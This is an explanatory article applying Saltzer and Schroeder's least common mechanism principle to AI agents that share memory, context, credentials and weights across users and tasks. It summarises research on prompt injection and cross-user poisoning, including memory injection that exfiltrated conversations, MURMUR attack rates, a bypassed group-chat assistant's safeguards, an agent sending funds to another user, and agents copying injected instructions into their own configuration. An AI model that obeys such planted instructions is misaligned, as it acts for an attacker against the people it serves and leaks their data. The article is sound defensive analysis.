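# Least common mechanism and shared context across users and tasks in AI agents

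## The principle of least common mechanism and the parts that agents share

Least common mechanism is the computer security principle that designers should minimize the mechanisms users share. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for multi-user systems in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. A shared mechanism can carry information from one user to another, and a fault in it can harm both. The principle now also applies to AI agents, since one agent may work for a whole office and carry the same text, stored notes and access rights from job to job.

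Suppose a firm runs an assistant for its staff, including Alice in finance and Bob in sales. The assistant is an agent, which here means a language model that calls tools in a loop to complete a task. Alice asks it to reconcile invoices, and Bob asks it to draft an offer to a customer. Each job is a separate task with its own purpose, data and permissions. Alice and Bob are principals, the people or organisations on whose authority the agent acts. If the company that hosts the assistant also serves a rival firm from the same installation, the two firms are its tenants, and each is entitled to keep its data from the other.

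The model's context window is all the text it reads when it produces its next output, including instructions, the conversation so far and tool results. Anything that has to last longer goes into a memory store, a set of records outside the model that the software puts back into the context in later sessions. Suppose Alice says on Monday that all amounts are in Swiss francs, and the assistant saves this. On Tuesday it prices Bob's offer in francs, although his customer pays in euros. The saved remark is shared state, because the assistant wrote it while serving one principal and read it while serving another. The damage to Bob's offer is contamination. If the assistant had saved a salary from Alice's files and copied it into Bob's draft, that would have been disclosure, which means information reaching someone not entitled to it.

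Neither accident needs an attacker, but an attacker can use the same route. In a prompt injection, text that the agent reads makes it follow someone other than its principal. A fraudster could hide a sentence in one of Alice's invoices, and that sentence could pass into the memory store and influence what the assistant does when it next works for Bob.

Common mechanism is a broader idea than shared state. It covers any component that more than one user or task depends on, even if nobody can write to it. A currency table that nobody at the firm can edit carries no messages between Alice and Bob, but a wrong rate in it affects them both.

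### The 1975 wording and its two reasons

The rule is to minimise "mechanism common to more than one user and depended on by all users". Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons for it, each about a different danger.

One reason to limit sharing, according to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), is that every shared part is a possible information path between users. They single out parts with shared variables, which is storage that one user's activity changes and another's reads. Information can leak this way without anyone intending it. Smith (2012), reviewing their list of principles, compares this to two weakly shielded audio cables in one bundle, where a loud signal on one leaks into the other.

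The other reason concerns certification, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as checking that a protection mechanism is accurate, correct and complete. A part on which all users depend has to satisfy every one of them, which is presumably harder than satisfying a few. Alice may not mind an assistant that occasionally files a document under the wrong client, but Bob minds a great deal because his clients compete with one another. If they share the filing component, it has to meet Bob's stricter standard, or he has to accept the errors that Alice tolerates.

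Saltzer and Schroeder's example is a new function that a designer could put either in the supervisor, the privileged program that runs the machine for everybody, or in a library procedure that each user can treat as his own. All users share a function in the supervisor, so a mistake in it can harm every one of them. They recommend the library, because users who distrust the function can then replace it or do without it, and so avoid being harmed by a mistake in it. Janson's master's thesis from the period, *Removing the Dynamic Linker from the Security Kernel of a Computing Utility*, describes an actual case. The dynamic linker connects a running program to the routines it calls, and Janson designed one that runs outside the security kernel, so that the part needing certification could be smaller and simpler.

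The firm faces the same choice with an agent. It can write a rule for formatting offers into the instructions that begin every session, or publish the rule and let each employee add it to his own instructions. Under the second arrangement, Bob can leave out a rule that spoils his work.

The library example puzzles people because a library is shared too. In a comment on the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Star Wars and Least Common Mechanism* (2005), a reader called Nikita argued that the principle does not apply to shared libraries, because they have no shared data through which information could flow. Nikita also pointed out that when widely used JPEG software turned out to have a flaw, the impact was large but programmers fixed it fairly quickly, while hundreds of home-made versions would have had many more flaws. The argument seems right about the information path but less complete about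 certification. A bug in a popular library still appears in every copy, though each user is free to refuse the library.

There are good reasons to share code, and Saltzer and Schroeder call their principles warnings, not prohibitions. If a design violates one, the designer should review it and make sure that the trouble is "accounted for or is unimportant". Cost is another reason to share. Smith observes that mutually suspicious users shared machines through the 1980s because separate ones were too expensive, and that by 2012 falling prices had led people to follow the principle of least common mechanism "by default, not intention". Large language models have partly restored the economic pressure to share, because few firms would buy a separate set of accelerators for each employee.

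### Where the principle came from, and whether it reaches tasks

Saltzer and Schroeder cite an earlier source for the minimising sentence. SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), credits the sentence to a 1974 publication by Gerald Popek and the remark about information paths to Saltzer and Schroeder, in guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-8(2) Least Common Mechanism*. Popek's text is probably his contribution to *Security kernels* (1974), by Lipner, Wulf and colleagues, in the proceedings of that May's National Computer Conference. The dates fit, since Saltzer's *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, a July 1974 article about an early time-sharing system, gives five design principles and omits this one.

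Control SA-8(2) requires an organisation to apply the principle in systems or components that the organisation selects. Its guidance also extends the principle slightly, from people to parts of a system: different components should not use the same mechanism to access a resource. For agents, the principle needs a similar extension from people to tasks. Alice's payroll task and her task of reading job applications from strangers are both hers, but they differ in the data they may access and in who can insert text into them.

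Saltzer describes a planned Multics feature for that case, in which a user chooses a compartment when logging in. A user called Jones could make some files accessible to himself only in compartment "a", and run a borrowed, unaudited program only in compartment "b", where the program could not reach those files. The feature was still unfinished in 1973. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to agents, because an agent that reads a stranger's document is running something borrowed and unaudited.

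### A leak that least privilege and complete mediation leave open

Two other 1975 principles sound similar to this one. Least privilege means every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means the system checks that every access to every object is authorized.

An episode from Multics shows how they differ from least common mechanism. Users shared a file by entering the names of permitted people in its access list. As a convenience, the system checked each new name and gave an error message if no such person existed. Saltzer reports that the designers soon realized anyone could enter a name and learn from the error message whether that person was a registered user. They dropped a proposed scheme for encoding names that would have required the check.

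The curious user needed no excess privilege, because a file's owner has to be able to edit its access list. The system could check his authority at every step and still reveal what he wanted to know. An error message exposed the information from the register of names, which all users share. One could stretch least privilege to cover this case by treating the ability to see that message as a privilege, but someone would first have to think of looking there, and asking which parts users share directs attention to it.

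The firm's assistant could leak information in the same way. Alice opens a confidential project called Falcon. Bob, who is allowed to create projects, happens to ask for one with that name, and the assistant replies that the name is taken.

Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed treating a secure system as a distributed one, whose security comes partly from the physical separation of its components and partly from trusted functions that mediate between them. Complete mediation applies to those trusted functions, while least common mechanism concerns how much there is to separate and what remains shared afterwards.

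### Noninterference

A stricter standard than "few shared parts" is no influence at all. Noninterference is the property that what one user does makes no difference to what another user observes. Let $x_A$ stand for everything Alice sends to the assistant, $x_B$ for everything Bob sends and $Y_B$ for the outputs Bob gets. Noninterference from Alice to Bob then requires

$$P(Y_B \mid x_A, x_B) = P(Y_B \mid \varnothing, x_B) \quad \text{for all } x_A \text{ and } x_B,$$

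where $\varnothing$ means that Alice sends nothing. The distribution of Bob's outputs is the same with and without Alice's inputs.

The formula compares distributions because a language model's output is usually partly random, so Bob may get two different answers to the same question even when Alice is not using the system. A tester therefore has to run Bob's request many times in each condition. Whether the equation holds also depends on what $Y_B$ includes. If it includes Bob's waiting time, a server that is slower when Alice is busy is enough to violate the equation.

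The closest concept in the 1975 paper is complete isolation, which the glossary describes as a system divided into compartments between which "no flow of information or control is possible." Saltzer and Schroeder point out that a user of a system that offers only isolation might as well have a private computer. But they also found isolation much easier to specify than controlled sharing, which raises one unexpected policy question after another.

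Noninterference is harder to apply within Alice and Bob's firm. If Alice tells the assistant that a supplier has moved, Bob's next letter should go to the new address, but the equation forbids that as strictly as it forbids the Swiss francs. Noninterference is a reasonable requirement between two tenants, but between colleagues it is more useful as a baseline, because the firm will want some departures from it and not others.

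### Write, read and act

For one user's activity to change another's results, three things have to happen in sequence. Call the shared state $S$. While the assistant serves Alice, a write function $W$ may change it. When Bob makes a request, a read function $R$ selects some of the state, and the model $f$ acts on the selection together with his request:

$$S' = W(S, x_A), \qquad r = R(S', x_B), \qquad y_B = f(x_B, r).$$

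In the example, $W$ saves the remark about francs, $R$ finds it on Tuesday because Bob's request also concerns amounts of money, and $f$ writes the wrong currency in Bob's offer. The offer would have the right currency if the assistant did not save the remark, if the search skipped records that came from Alice, or if the model treated the remark as applying only to her invoices.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant saves half of such remarks, the search brings a saved one into a fifth of Bob's requests, and the model misapplies it in half of those. The chance that one given request goes wrong is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 5 per cent. But the assistant only has to save the remark once for it to affect many requests. With the remark in the store, each request has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, and if the requests are independent, the chance of at least one bad result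 in twenty is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, about 88 per cent. Allowing for the even chance that the assistant never saved the remark, this falls to 44 per cent. An experiment that plants a record in the store by hand and measures only $f$ gives little information about how often the whole chain completes. Even a low failure rate per request can make a failure likely if the record stays for months.

Defences are also more reliable at some links than at others. $R$ can be ordinary software with a filter that never returns Alice's records to Bob. $W$ can be ordinary software too, unless the model decides what to save. A defence at $f$, however, depends on the model's behaviour. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is a weak basis for a security guarantee, because a probabilistic gatekeeper might correctly refuse 99 per cent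 of unauthorised requests and an attacker can still exploit the remaining 1 per cent.

### The parts an agent has in common

Six parts of an ordinary agent can serve more than one user or task. One of them, the prefix cache, stores intermediate results so that a model server can reuse them when a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. The table shows common arrangements, and particular products vary.

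| Part | Who writes it | Who reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, during training | The model server, for every request | Until the developer replaces the model |
| Context window | The principal, the agent, its tools, and whoever wrote the documents it opens | The model, at each output | Usually one session; a group thread can stay open for weeks |
| Memory store | The agent; sometimes users or an administrator | The agent, in any later session whose search finds the record | Until someone deletes the record or it expires |
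| Prefix cache | The model server, as a by-product of each prompt | The model server, when a later prompt has the same beginning | Usually minutes or hours |
| Credentials | An administrator, or the user who grants access | The agent's tools, at each call | Until they expire or someone revokes them |
| Tool connection | The operator who sets it up; later calls can change its state, for instance which account is logged in | Any task that calls the tool | As long as the connection stays open |

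The context window comes closest to what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by shared variables. The model can read everything in it at once, and an outside observer can't readily tell which input sentence led to which output sentence. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the problem this causes for information-flow control, a technique that labels data and tracks the labels through a program. When data with different labels go into a language model, one can at present only assume that the output carries all of them. Eventually every item carries every label, and the labels become useless. If Alice's and Bob's material is in the same context, the safe assumption is that each answer contains something of both.

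Credentials mainly carry authority rather than text. If the assistant holds one password that opens both Alice's ledgers and Bob's customer files, a request from Bob can reach Alice's ledgers even if no record passes through memory. The assistant then becomes a confused deputy, a program that uses authority granted by one party for the purposes of another.

### Model weights, and training on what users write

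The weights are the most widely shared part of all, often common to millions of people, and in normal operation they carry nothing from one of them to another. The model server reads the weights and leaves them as they were. In the notation above, $W(S, x_A) = S$ whatever Alice types, so $R$ and $f$ have nothing of hers to work with. The model may appear to remember what she said a minute ago, but the software has only sent the earlier text again, in the context window. (The machines that hold the weights are a separate matter, since a heavy job from Alice can make Bob wait.)

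Fixed weights address the concern about information paths but not the one about certification. If the model tends to obey instructions it finds in invoices, that problem affects every user, and nobody can certify that it is gone. Christodorescu and colleagues count the model as part of an agent's trusted computing base, the components on which the security of the whole system depends, and they note that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind that a user could substitute another function or decline to use the shared one, but Bob can do so only if his firm offers a choice of models.

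Training on user data can carry information from one user to another. A provider may train its next model on collected conversations, or the firm may train a model further on its own correspondence. The training run is then a write, and $S'$ differs from $S$ partly because of what Alice typed. Language models can reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, so an account number from her invoices could in principle appear in an answer to Bob. This may be unlikely for any given sentence, but noninterference no longer follows from the design, so somebody has to test for it. A leak is also harder to repair. An administrator can delete a record from a memory store, but weights contain no entry for Alice's invoice, and the sure remedy is to train again without it. The leak could reach only colleagues if the firm trained the model for itself, or other tenants as well if the provider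 trained it for all its customers.

### The principle in recent work on agents

Security researchers have recently urged agent developers to return to the 1975 list, but they have seldom drawn on least common mechanism. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) base their case on least privilege, complete mediation, psychological acceptability (protection that people find easy to use) and defence in depth, a later addition that calls for several independent layers of protection. They warn that agents with memory can inadvertently bring up sensitive data from earlier sessions. Their AgentSandbox design gives each task a fresh agent and discards it afterwards, but they justify this by defence in depth and least privilege.

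That substitution is older than agents. Smith counted least common mechanism among the five 1975 principles that still thrived in 2012, yet he left it off the list in his own textbook. He wrote that defence in depth echoes it but addresses a separate problem. A designer following defence in depth might add a filter in front of a memory store that Alice and Bob share, to stop attacks that get past the previous barrier. Under least common mechanism, the designer would first ask whether Alice and Bob need to share the store.

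Christodorescu and colleagues examine eleven attacks on real agents and tabulate the principles each one violated. The table has columns for least privilege, complete mediation, secure information flow, tamper resistance of the trusted computing base, and the human as weak link, but none for least common mechanism. In their case descriptions, they find a violation of secure information flow in all eleven attacks. That principle covers information paths, but it does not distinguish the attacks in which a part shared by several tasks made the harm worse. In one such attack, on ChatGPT's macOS app, text from an untrusted document or website got into the app's saved memories and made the app send the user's conversations to the attacker's server from then on. They classify this attack under information flow and tamper resistance. Both labels fit, but neither shows that every later conversation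 used the same memory store. Their cases mostly involve an outsider attacking one person's agent, and a table of leaks between colleagues might have needed other columns.

The question behind the principle does come up in their discussion of permissions. A user asks an agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then to summarise the same issue. The two tasks need different permissions, and by the second request the context may already contain text written by strangers. One option, they write, is to reset the context and work out the permissions again. This is a simple form of context isolation, which means giving each user or task its own context and letting only declared data pass between contexts. They consider the reset secure but note that it could make the agent less useful, because it erases what the agent had learned. How to change an agent's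 permissions safely while untrusted text is still in its context is a problem they leave open.

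## One context window for several users or tasks

An agent would not need a reset between users or tasks if its model could keep the passages in its context apart. The argument against this is that any token (a word or piece of a word) in the context can affect any output that follows it, and that nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between passages. If both claims are true, a context with material from Alice and Bob is a shared variable in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, because either of them can write to it and the answers to both depend on what it contains.

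The sequence of write, read and act is also shorter than for the memory store. Alice's message enters the context as soon as she sends it, and the model reads the whole context whenever it answers Bob. Writing and reading are therefore certain, so the outcome depends only on $f$, the link where a defence relies on the model's behaviour.

### Why any token can affect the output

Today's language models mostly rely on attention, a calculation in which each token collects information from itself and the tokens before it. For every token $i$ the model computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each a list of numbers. The match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ sets a weight $a_{ij}$, and token $i$ then collects the values in proportion to the weights:

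$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. An exponential is always positive, so every earlier token gets a weight above zero, however poor the match.

Many irrelevant tokens can together outweigh a relevant one, even if each has a tiny weight. In an invented example, a token in Bob's request scores 5 and each of 1,000 tokens from Alice's invoices scores 0. Bob's token has about 148 times the weight of any one of Alice's, but Alice's tokens together have 87 per cent of the total weight. Trained models usually separate relevant from irrelevant text far better than this, and they repeat the calculation over many layers. Some also restrict attention to nearby tokens in certain layers, although information can still travel further in several steps.

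Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, warn that anything in an agent's context may influence what the agent does. Text can have this effect without containing a hidden command. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent finds one that an attacker wrote. The attacker then decides what the agent installs, even though the agent is still doing the task the user gave it.

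The premise is only that Alice's sentences can affect Bob's answers. Most of them will make no visible difference, and the formula can't be used to predict which ones will.

### Training and role labels as a boundary

Developers try to create a boundary within the context by labeling each part with a role and training the model to prefer instructions from higher roles. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's five roles, from most to least trusted, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A web page the agent opens has the tool role, so the model should follow a request from Alice over a command on that page.

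The training has an effect. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models learn the hierarchy even from data that wasn't designed to teach it, because replies in ordinary chat logs nearly always obey the system's instructions. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of group assistants, tested four models with standard injections hidden in tool results. No model obeyed more than 3.8 per cent of them in either test setting, which is evidence that labels have some effect.

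But the style of the text inside the labels also affects which role the model assigns to it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role it assigns to each token. When the researchers removed the role tags from a conversation, the model inferred the roles from writing style. When they put the entire conversation inside user tags, the probes still identified passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning as its reasoning. Probes show how a model represents text, not what it does next, so these tests don't measure how often attacks succeed. *When Context Gets Root* reports that forged labels work in attacks that make tool output look more privileged, and the probe results suggest why. Many agents also add their own markers around notes and tool descriptions. Li and colleagues found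 that these markers are plain text, so whoever writes the enclosed passage can imitate them.

Computers have stricter boundaries than this. A processor can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, and it then will not run anything in a writable region. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with language models, which receive trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single stream of tokens, and whose learned separation of the two is mostly a best-effort heuristic. Attention does have one strict boundary. The software sets each token's weights on later tokens to exactly zero, so no information reaches it from them. A server could do the same between Alice's passages and Bob's, but Bob's answer would then depend only on his own material, which would in effect give him a separate context.

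A learned boundary has a failure rate, which is measured only on the texts that somebody tried. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures but does not prove that persistent attackers will always evade separation that depends on the model. It also concedes that better models can substantially reduce successful attacks, while controls outside the model take effort and make the agent less useful. A low failure rate may be good enough for a firm whose worst case is a misfiled document, but two rival tenants should want a boundary enforced outside the model.

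### How software assembles a context

The labels also depend on the harness, the software that assigns them and gathers text from many places before each call to the model. Li and colleagues examined the harnesses of 12 widely used agents, including the programming agents Codex and Claude Code and the personal assistant OpenClaw. They describe each source of text by its content, role and scope. A source with user scope enters the context in all of one person's projects, one with project scope in only one project, and one with session scope in only one running instance of the agent.

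Alice's remark about Swiss francs concerned her invoices, so it needed project scope at most. It spoiled Bob's offer because the assistant kept it in a store that also applied to him.

Li and colleagues built a tool to find out which sources each harness uses. It planted random marker strings in suspected sources and intercepted what the harness sent to the model. The tool started the agent twice in one project and once in another, and a source whose marker appeared all three times had user scope. It confirmed 282 sources, between 15 and 41 per agent. Of these, 74 had user scope, 181 had project scope and 27 had session scope. Some are text that few users would think of as input, such as file names or the short messages that programmers attach to their changes. Harnesses put 183 of the sources in the system role, which is the most trusted. The same kind of text can also enter in different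 roles depending on the harness. Codex and Claude Code put a project's notes for the agent in the user role, while Cline and OpenClaw put them in the system role.

Material crosses scopes when the agent copies it from a narrow source into a wider one. The text of a web page stays in context for one session, but if the agent writes a sentence from it into a project file, that sentence comes back in every later session on that project. Li and colleagues listed 1,761 pairs of sources in which copying would give the text a higher role, a wider scope or both; 821 of them widen the scope. They tested each pair in two rounds. First, they put an instruction with a harmless, recognisable effect in the lower source and checked whether the agent copied it to the higher one. Then they deleted the original, restarted the agent and gave it an unrelated request. With GPT-5.5, the copied instruction reached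 the model in 1,315 cases, and the agent carried it out in 1,034, nearly three in five of all pairs.

These numbers count open routes and don't measure how often a real attack would succeed. The researchers' tool wrote each instruction with knowledge of the harness and the required file format, but its wording was simple, and the researchers expect a human attacker to do better. Approval settings also matter, since ten of the twelve agents could rewrite their own configuration files in a mode that skips human approval. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released versions intended to reduce the problem.

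Li and colleagues want vendors to publish a context manifest, a list of every source with its role and scope. A designer who wants to minimise common mechanism needs that list first, because even a careful user of these agents cannot currently tell what two of her projects share.

### MURMUR and the group assistant

Even a perfect hierarchy of roles would not separate Alice's instructions from Bob's, because both write in the user role. Patlan and colleagues study the resulting attack, which they call cross-user poisoning. One member of a group sends the assistant an ordinary-looking message that sets a rule, and the assistant later applies the rule while serving someone else. Defences against prompt injection often look for instructions in places that should hold only data. A group assistant has to take instructions from every member, so such a defence would flag many legitimate messages.

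In MURMUR, a test framework by Patlan and colleagues, the assistant has one persistent transcript. Each entry names its speaker, and the assistant reads all of it, including the results of tool calls it made for other people. The users, played by a language model, see only the messages about their own task. Patlan and colleagues adapted existing single-user tests for groups. For example, a flight booking became a conversation with a customer who knows the dates and a companion who has the payment details. They paired 111 tasks with 14 attacks across an airline desk, an office workspace and Slack, which gave 495 combinations. An attack counted as a success only if the assistant performed the attacker's chosen actions while serving an innocent user.

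The table gives success rates in per cent for one attack and one innocent task in the same session. The first two columns of figures are averages over the three settings.

| Model | Cross-user attack | Same, with an input filter | Cross-user attack, Slack only | Injection in a tool result, Slack only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9 | 56.3 | 98 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4 | 43.3 | 82 | 1.9 |
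| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0 | 30.7 | 46 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8 | 6.8 | 3 | 1.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4 almost never followed a command in a tool result, yet it followed nearly every cross-user message in Slack. The two kinds of attack used different wording, which may explain part of the 97-point gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. The smallest model did well by this measure, possibly because it is worse at carrying any instruction over to a later task. All four models date from the first half of 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. Patlan and colleagues propose that models follow cross-user messages because they learn to distinguish roles but not individual users. If so, any later model trained the same way would also be affected.

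With five innocent tasks in a session, the attack reached at least one of them in about 59 per cent of Slack sessions, 61 per cent of airline sessions and 86 per cent of workspace sessions. In most of those sessions it reached four or all five, presumably because the assistant's replies that follow the rule join the transcript and reinforce it. A calculation that treats requests as independent, like the one about Swiss francs, would therefore misjudge the damage within a single session.

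Two live products failed in the same way on a Discord server that the researchers controlled. After the researchers got past the safeguards of Continua, a group-chat assistant, it made a reminder for one user that contained a link from another. ElizaOS, a framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency, sent funds to another user's account.

Without an attacker, GPT-4.1's success rate per task held up when three or four tasks shared a transcript, and it needed fewer tool calls per task because it could reuse what it had already looked up. With five tasks, the success rate fell and the number of calls rose sharply.

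Patlan and colleagues also tested a defence. When a user first writes, a small model classifies the message as part of an existing task or a new one, and the assistant then sees only the history of that task's group. No attack succeeded in any setting. GPT-4.1 completed 66.7 per cent of Slack tasks with the defence, compared with 81.3 per cent without it, because the classifier sometimes cut users off from messages they needed. Its completion rate rose by about three points in the workspace setting and fell by about the same amount in the airline setting. The absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attackers did not try to trick the classifier into placing them in a victim's group, and the classifier is itself a language model that reads what they write. An attacker who belongs to the group can still do everything described above.

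### One model call for all robots, or one for each

Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) make a more direct comparison in *When Prompts Control Robots*, using simulated kitchen robots. In their first test, a single model call chose the next action for every robot from a prompt listing what each one saw. They put a false notice among the first robot's observations, designed to make it break a mug and an egg, and left the second robot's observations clean. They then repeated the test with a separate call for each robot, so the notice never appeared among the second robot's observations.

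The second robot did some of the attacker's work in three of five runs with the shared call, and in none of five with separate calls. If the arrangement made no difference, all three contaminated runs would fall on the shared side by chance about one time in twelve. But an earlier phase of the study ran the same shared condition five more times, and the second robot did some of the attacker's work in all five. Eight out of ten against none out of five would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. The effect is probably real in this system, but there are too few runs to estimate its size, and the study covers only one model, GPT-4o-mini, in one simulated kitchen.

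Separate calls did not protect the first robot, which still saw the notice. It carried out an average of 4.4 of the attacker's actions per run, up from 0.8, because the model could no longer pass the work to the other robot. The share of the attacker's goals that the team achieved fell from 90 to 50 per cent. When both robots saw the notice, both were affected, whether the calls were shared or separate.

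Even with separate calls, the robots still shared a planner and a memory. In three of the five runs, the planner, which had read the notice, put the attacker's jobs on the second robot's list, but the robot ignored them because they conflicted with its assigned task. Nagaraja and colleagues then wrote a version of the notice that presented the damage as a way to protect that task. This version entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in the second robot's stated reasons in four. In one run, the robot acted on it after finishing its own work. They did not test giving the robots separate memories.

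A notice seen by the first robot in the list affected later robots, but a notice seen by the last robot never affected earlier ones. A likelier explanation than the paper's is that this model assigns unwelcome jobs to robots later in the list. When both robots saw the notice, the second averaged 7.2 of the attacker's actions and the first 2.4. The paper concludes that the model has already chosen the earlier robot's action before it reads the notice, which looks doubtful because all the observations are in the prompt, and the model reads the prompt before it produces any action. The paper's advice to put untrusted material last in a prompt may help with this model, but the way attention works gives no reason to rely on it.

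### A group chat whose members want a common context

Suppose Alice, Bob and a colleague plan a trade fair in one channel with the assistant. If Alice changes the hotel, Bob's booking should change too, so the group needs a shared context. Sharing also creates a risk. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that in GroupChat, an AutoGen framework feature that gives several agents one message history, a single poisoned contribution reaches every agent that later reads the history.

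Much of the current software was originally designed for one user. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) observes that a personal assistant can reasonably assume its messages come from a trusted operator, but not once someone adds it to a group channel. Yang, Lai and colleagues, in *GroupMemBench*, find the same single-user assumption in memory systems and the benchmarks that test them.

Under the principle, the members should share only what the task requires, which here is the conversation they can all see. Tool results can add private information to that shared context. If the assistant opens Alice's personnel file to check her travel allowance, a later answer to Bob can draw on the file even though it never appeared in the channel. To prevent this, the software could read the file in a separate context and bring back only the allowance. The software can also identify who sent each message,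 so it can check, outside the model, whether the sender may change somebody else's booking. Bob could still mislead the group with a wrong price, but that risk exists without an assistant too.

### One user with two unrelated tasks

Alice has the assistant check the payroll, then asks it in the same session to rank job applications from strangers. She is the only user, and nothing in the context is secret from her. But any applicant can now give text to an agent that has her colleagues' salaries in its context and may be able to send email.

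Separating users does not help with this. MURMUR's defence assigns people to a task when they first write, so Alice would stay in her payroll group after she changed the subject. The three scopes that Li and colleagues found in harnesses don't help either, because none of them corresponds to a task. A session, for example, lasts as long as the agent keeps running.

There is little reason to keep the two jobs together. Patlan and colleagues saw some benefit from a common context when two tasks were related, but information about payroll is of little use in handling applications, or the reverse. It is harder to say where one task ends. If Alice asks for a reconciliation of invoices and then for a letter to the supplier whose invoice was wrong, the letter needs the result of the reconciliation, so a change of topic is a poor signal that a new task has begun. A change in the data the agent may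 read, or in who can write to it, is a better signal, and the software can detect it from the tools a request needs. If the agent started a fresh context at that point, Alice would have to add a sentence or two of explanation.

### A summary handed from one agent to another

Alice could instead have one agent read the applications and pass a short summary to another agent that prepares the payroll. The payroll agent then never sees what the applicants wrote. But the model that wrote the summary read every application, so any of them may have influenced any sentence in it. Passing the summary on involves two decisions that information-flow control calls declassification, which permits the release of particular sensitive information, and endorsement, which allows particular untrusted data to count as trusted for a defined purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that authorising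 such exceptions securely is a longstanding difficulty.

Summaries can also make a false claim more believable. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports tests on teams of agents that used the model Gemma4-31B. When a malicious teammate argued for a wrong answer, the attack succeeded at most 8.9 per cent of the time. When the same kind of claim appeared in a stored record of earlier work, with no malicious agent present, it succeeded 48.8 to 64.6 per cent of the time. A summary passed between agents is not quite the same as a stored record, but it also presents the work as settled and leaves out the discussion in which someone might have objected. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a similar problem arises without an attacker, when agents build on one another's messages and small inaccuracies gradually become a false consensus.

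A summary may leave out information its reader needs. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a user asks an agent to send two people feedback on their websites. This coordinating agent hands the messaging to a second agent, which also sends a third person a link that the user never mentioned. The second agent includes the link in its report, but the coordinator's final answer mentions only the feedback, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. The paper proposes extending CaMeL to several agents. In CaMeL, the model writes a plan and a separate interpreter runs it under fixed rules. In the paper's example, the extension blocks this attack and still completes the task.

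A narrower format would give the payroll agent less to misread. The agent needs the name, salary and start date of each new employee, so the software can accept exactly those fields, check the salary against the approved range and ask Alice to confirm the names. A date field leaves no room for an applicant's instructions, though the payroll agent would still have no way to notice a wrong date.

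## How ordinary use by one person causes errors for another

When an agent stores something one user said and applies it to another user's request, it can cause an error by using correct information in the wrong context. The same mistake can happen with one person's information, as when an applicant writes the day she would like to begin and the agent that collects the dates passes it on as the day her contract starts. The payroll then has the wrong start date.

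*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this unintentional cross-user contamination. The earlier user means no harm, and the stored record is valid for that user's request. The agent later reuses it for someone to whom it doesn't apply, and that person gets a worse result. Alice's remark about Swiss francs fits the definition, since it was true of her invoices.

In the opening example, an agent answers questions about a database of patients. User A asks it to count the patients from last year. The agent takes this to mean the previous calendar year and correctly answers 0. User B asks the same question but specifies that "last year" means the past 12 months, and correctly gets 2. The agent stores that exchange. User C then asks the question in A's words and also gets 2, which is wrong. The number is plausible, and C can't know that it came from B's definition. "Last year"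 is ambiguous, and some people in C's position would have meant the past 12 months. But the agent changed its interpretation because of what another user had said, without asking C.

The store kept B's definition but lost the condition that it applied only to B's question. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that a write to shared memory should narrow or preserve a record's scope and "never silently widen it".

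### The same request with and without the earlier record

To show that the earlier exchange causes the error, Yang and colleagues run the later request twice. Let $S$ be the shared state before the earlier user's request $x_s$, and $S^+ = W(S, x_s)$ the state after the agent has stored it. The later request $x_v$ then produces two outputs:

$$y^- = f(x_v, R(S, x_v)), \qquad y^+ = f(x_v, R(S^+, x_v)).$$

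The two runs differ only in the stored exchange. If $y^-$ is right and the stored exchange makes $y^+$ wrong, the run counts as contaminated. The test resembles noninterference, except that it allows changes that don't harm the later user.

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions by hand, each reasonable for the person who asks for it. Twenty-five are for EHRAgent, an agent that answers questions about hospital records by writing database code. EHRAgent stores each finished question with its background knowledge and code, and uses similar entries as examples later. Eleven of its conventions concern the MIMIC-III database and 14 concern the eICU database. The other nine conventions are for MURMUR's Slack workspace. They paired each convention with up to three later requests that the agent could answer correctly without it, and ran each pair three times with GPT-4o.

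The conventions fall into three types. A semantic convention changes what a word means. In one Slack case, the agent tells a user that the #general channel is only for official announcements, and the user agrees. A later user wants a survey posted in the channel with the most members, which is #general, but the agent posts it in #random and reaches half as many people. A transformation convention changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user needs only "zero" or "nonzero" for a dashboard. Another user asks how often a patient visited the hospital and gets "nonzero" when the answer is 1. A procedural convention changes the method. One user wants procedures ranked by the number of different patients who had them, for a utilization review. A later user wants them ranked by total occurrences but gets the first user's ranking.

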